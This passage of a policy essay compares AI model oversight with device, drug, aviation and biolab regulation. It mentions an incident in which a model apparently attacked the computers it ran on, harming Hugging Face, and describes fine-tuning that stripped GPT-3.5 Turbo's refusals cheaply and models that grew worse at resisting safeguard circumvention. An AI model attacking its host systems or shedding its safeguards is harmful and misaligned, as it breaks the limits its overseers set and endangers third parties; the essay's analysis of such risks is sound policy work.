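
Developers can fairly reply that they have strong reasons to protect their own systems, and that regulating internal use would slow research. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run at considerable cost. But OpenAI's mistake also harmed Hugging Face, much as other companies' insecure cameras harmed Dyn. California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use are a sensible start. The duty to test should begin when a model first gets access to systems where it could do real damage, even if the public will never use the model.

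### Published weights cannot be recalled

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the download page, but not the copies on other people's computers.

Device makers have a milder version of this problem. Some owners never install updates and some makers go out of business, so vulnerable cameras can stay online for years. The owner of a baby monitor would usually welcome a fix, but a criminal will keep whichever version of a model is most useful for crime. Devices also wear out, while a model's weights can be copied for almost nothing.

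Open weights also help defenders. With an open model, Hugging Face could investigate the attack without a commercial provider's permission, and the stolen credentials in its records stayed inside the company. A general ban on open weights would remove that option. An old open model may also become less dangerous as defenders get better tools, but only if people fix the flaws those tools find.

Since a developer can't take back published weights, testers should assess what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals, and should not count filters on the developer's own servers as safeguards. A developer could also offer the model through an app for a few months before publishing the weights. This would delay access to the weights for researchers and small companies, so it makes sense only for models near a dangerous level of ability.

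### The model in use may differ from the one tested

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, can undo a developer's safety work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) largely removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals somewhat.

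A model's behavior also depends on the instructions and software around it. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers it runs on during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The same weights can therefore look fairly safe in one set-up and dangerous in another, so a company that gives a model new tools or permissions may need new tests even if the weights stay the same.

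A newer version isn't always safer either. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on two models released in November 2026. OpenAI found that both had become worse at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards, and it adjusted what the models would refuse.

Updates can also break a device, and the Cyber Resilience Act regulates them according to their effects on the product. The European Commission's guidelines for AI models go by computing power instead. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Training on ten examples uses far less. The AI rules would be better if, like the device rules, they took account of a change's effects.

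Developers adjust their products too often for a full assessment after every change to be practical. They could run a short set of standard tests after small changes, and a full assessment when a model gains important abilities or access to new systems. A baby monitor maker that fine-tunes a model for its app should also run the short set, because the original developer can't know what the maker changed.

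### Are medicines, aircraft or laboratories better comparisons?

A model's unwanted tendencies are much more like a medicine's side effects than flaws in a device. Researchers can't reliably predict side effects from a drug's chemical structure, so they test the drug on many people and estimate how often each effect occurs. Regulators weigh the harm against the benefits, then keep collecting reports after approval. A similar approach would suit models, but developers can change a model after release, while a drug's molecule stays the same. Drug trials can also take years, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete. And regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses.

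Aviation offers a good model for investigating accidents. Independent bodies examine serious crashes and publish their findings, while METR and Redwood could examine only what their agreement with OpenAI covered. The Boeing 737 MAX also shows the danger of trusting a manufacturer's assessment of its own changes. US regulators left much of the review to Boeing, and the plane's new flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

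The calculations used in aircraft safety are harder to apply to AI models. Aircraft designers aim for less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they can estimate the risk partly from the known failure rates of components. Nobody can divide a model's weights into parts with known failure rates. But some methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants still work. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers used them to look for accidents that can happen even when every part works correctly. They found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but no publicly named role responsible for withdrawing the model.

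The closest comparison for the July incident is a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. Such laboratories match their containment to the hazard and take precautions from the first experiment, whether or not they plan to sell a product. A developer could likewise isolate its models more strictly as they become better at hacking. The comparison is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because laboratories try never to let germs out, while most developers eventually want millions of people to use their models.
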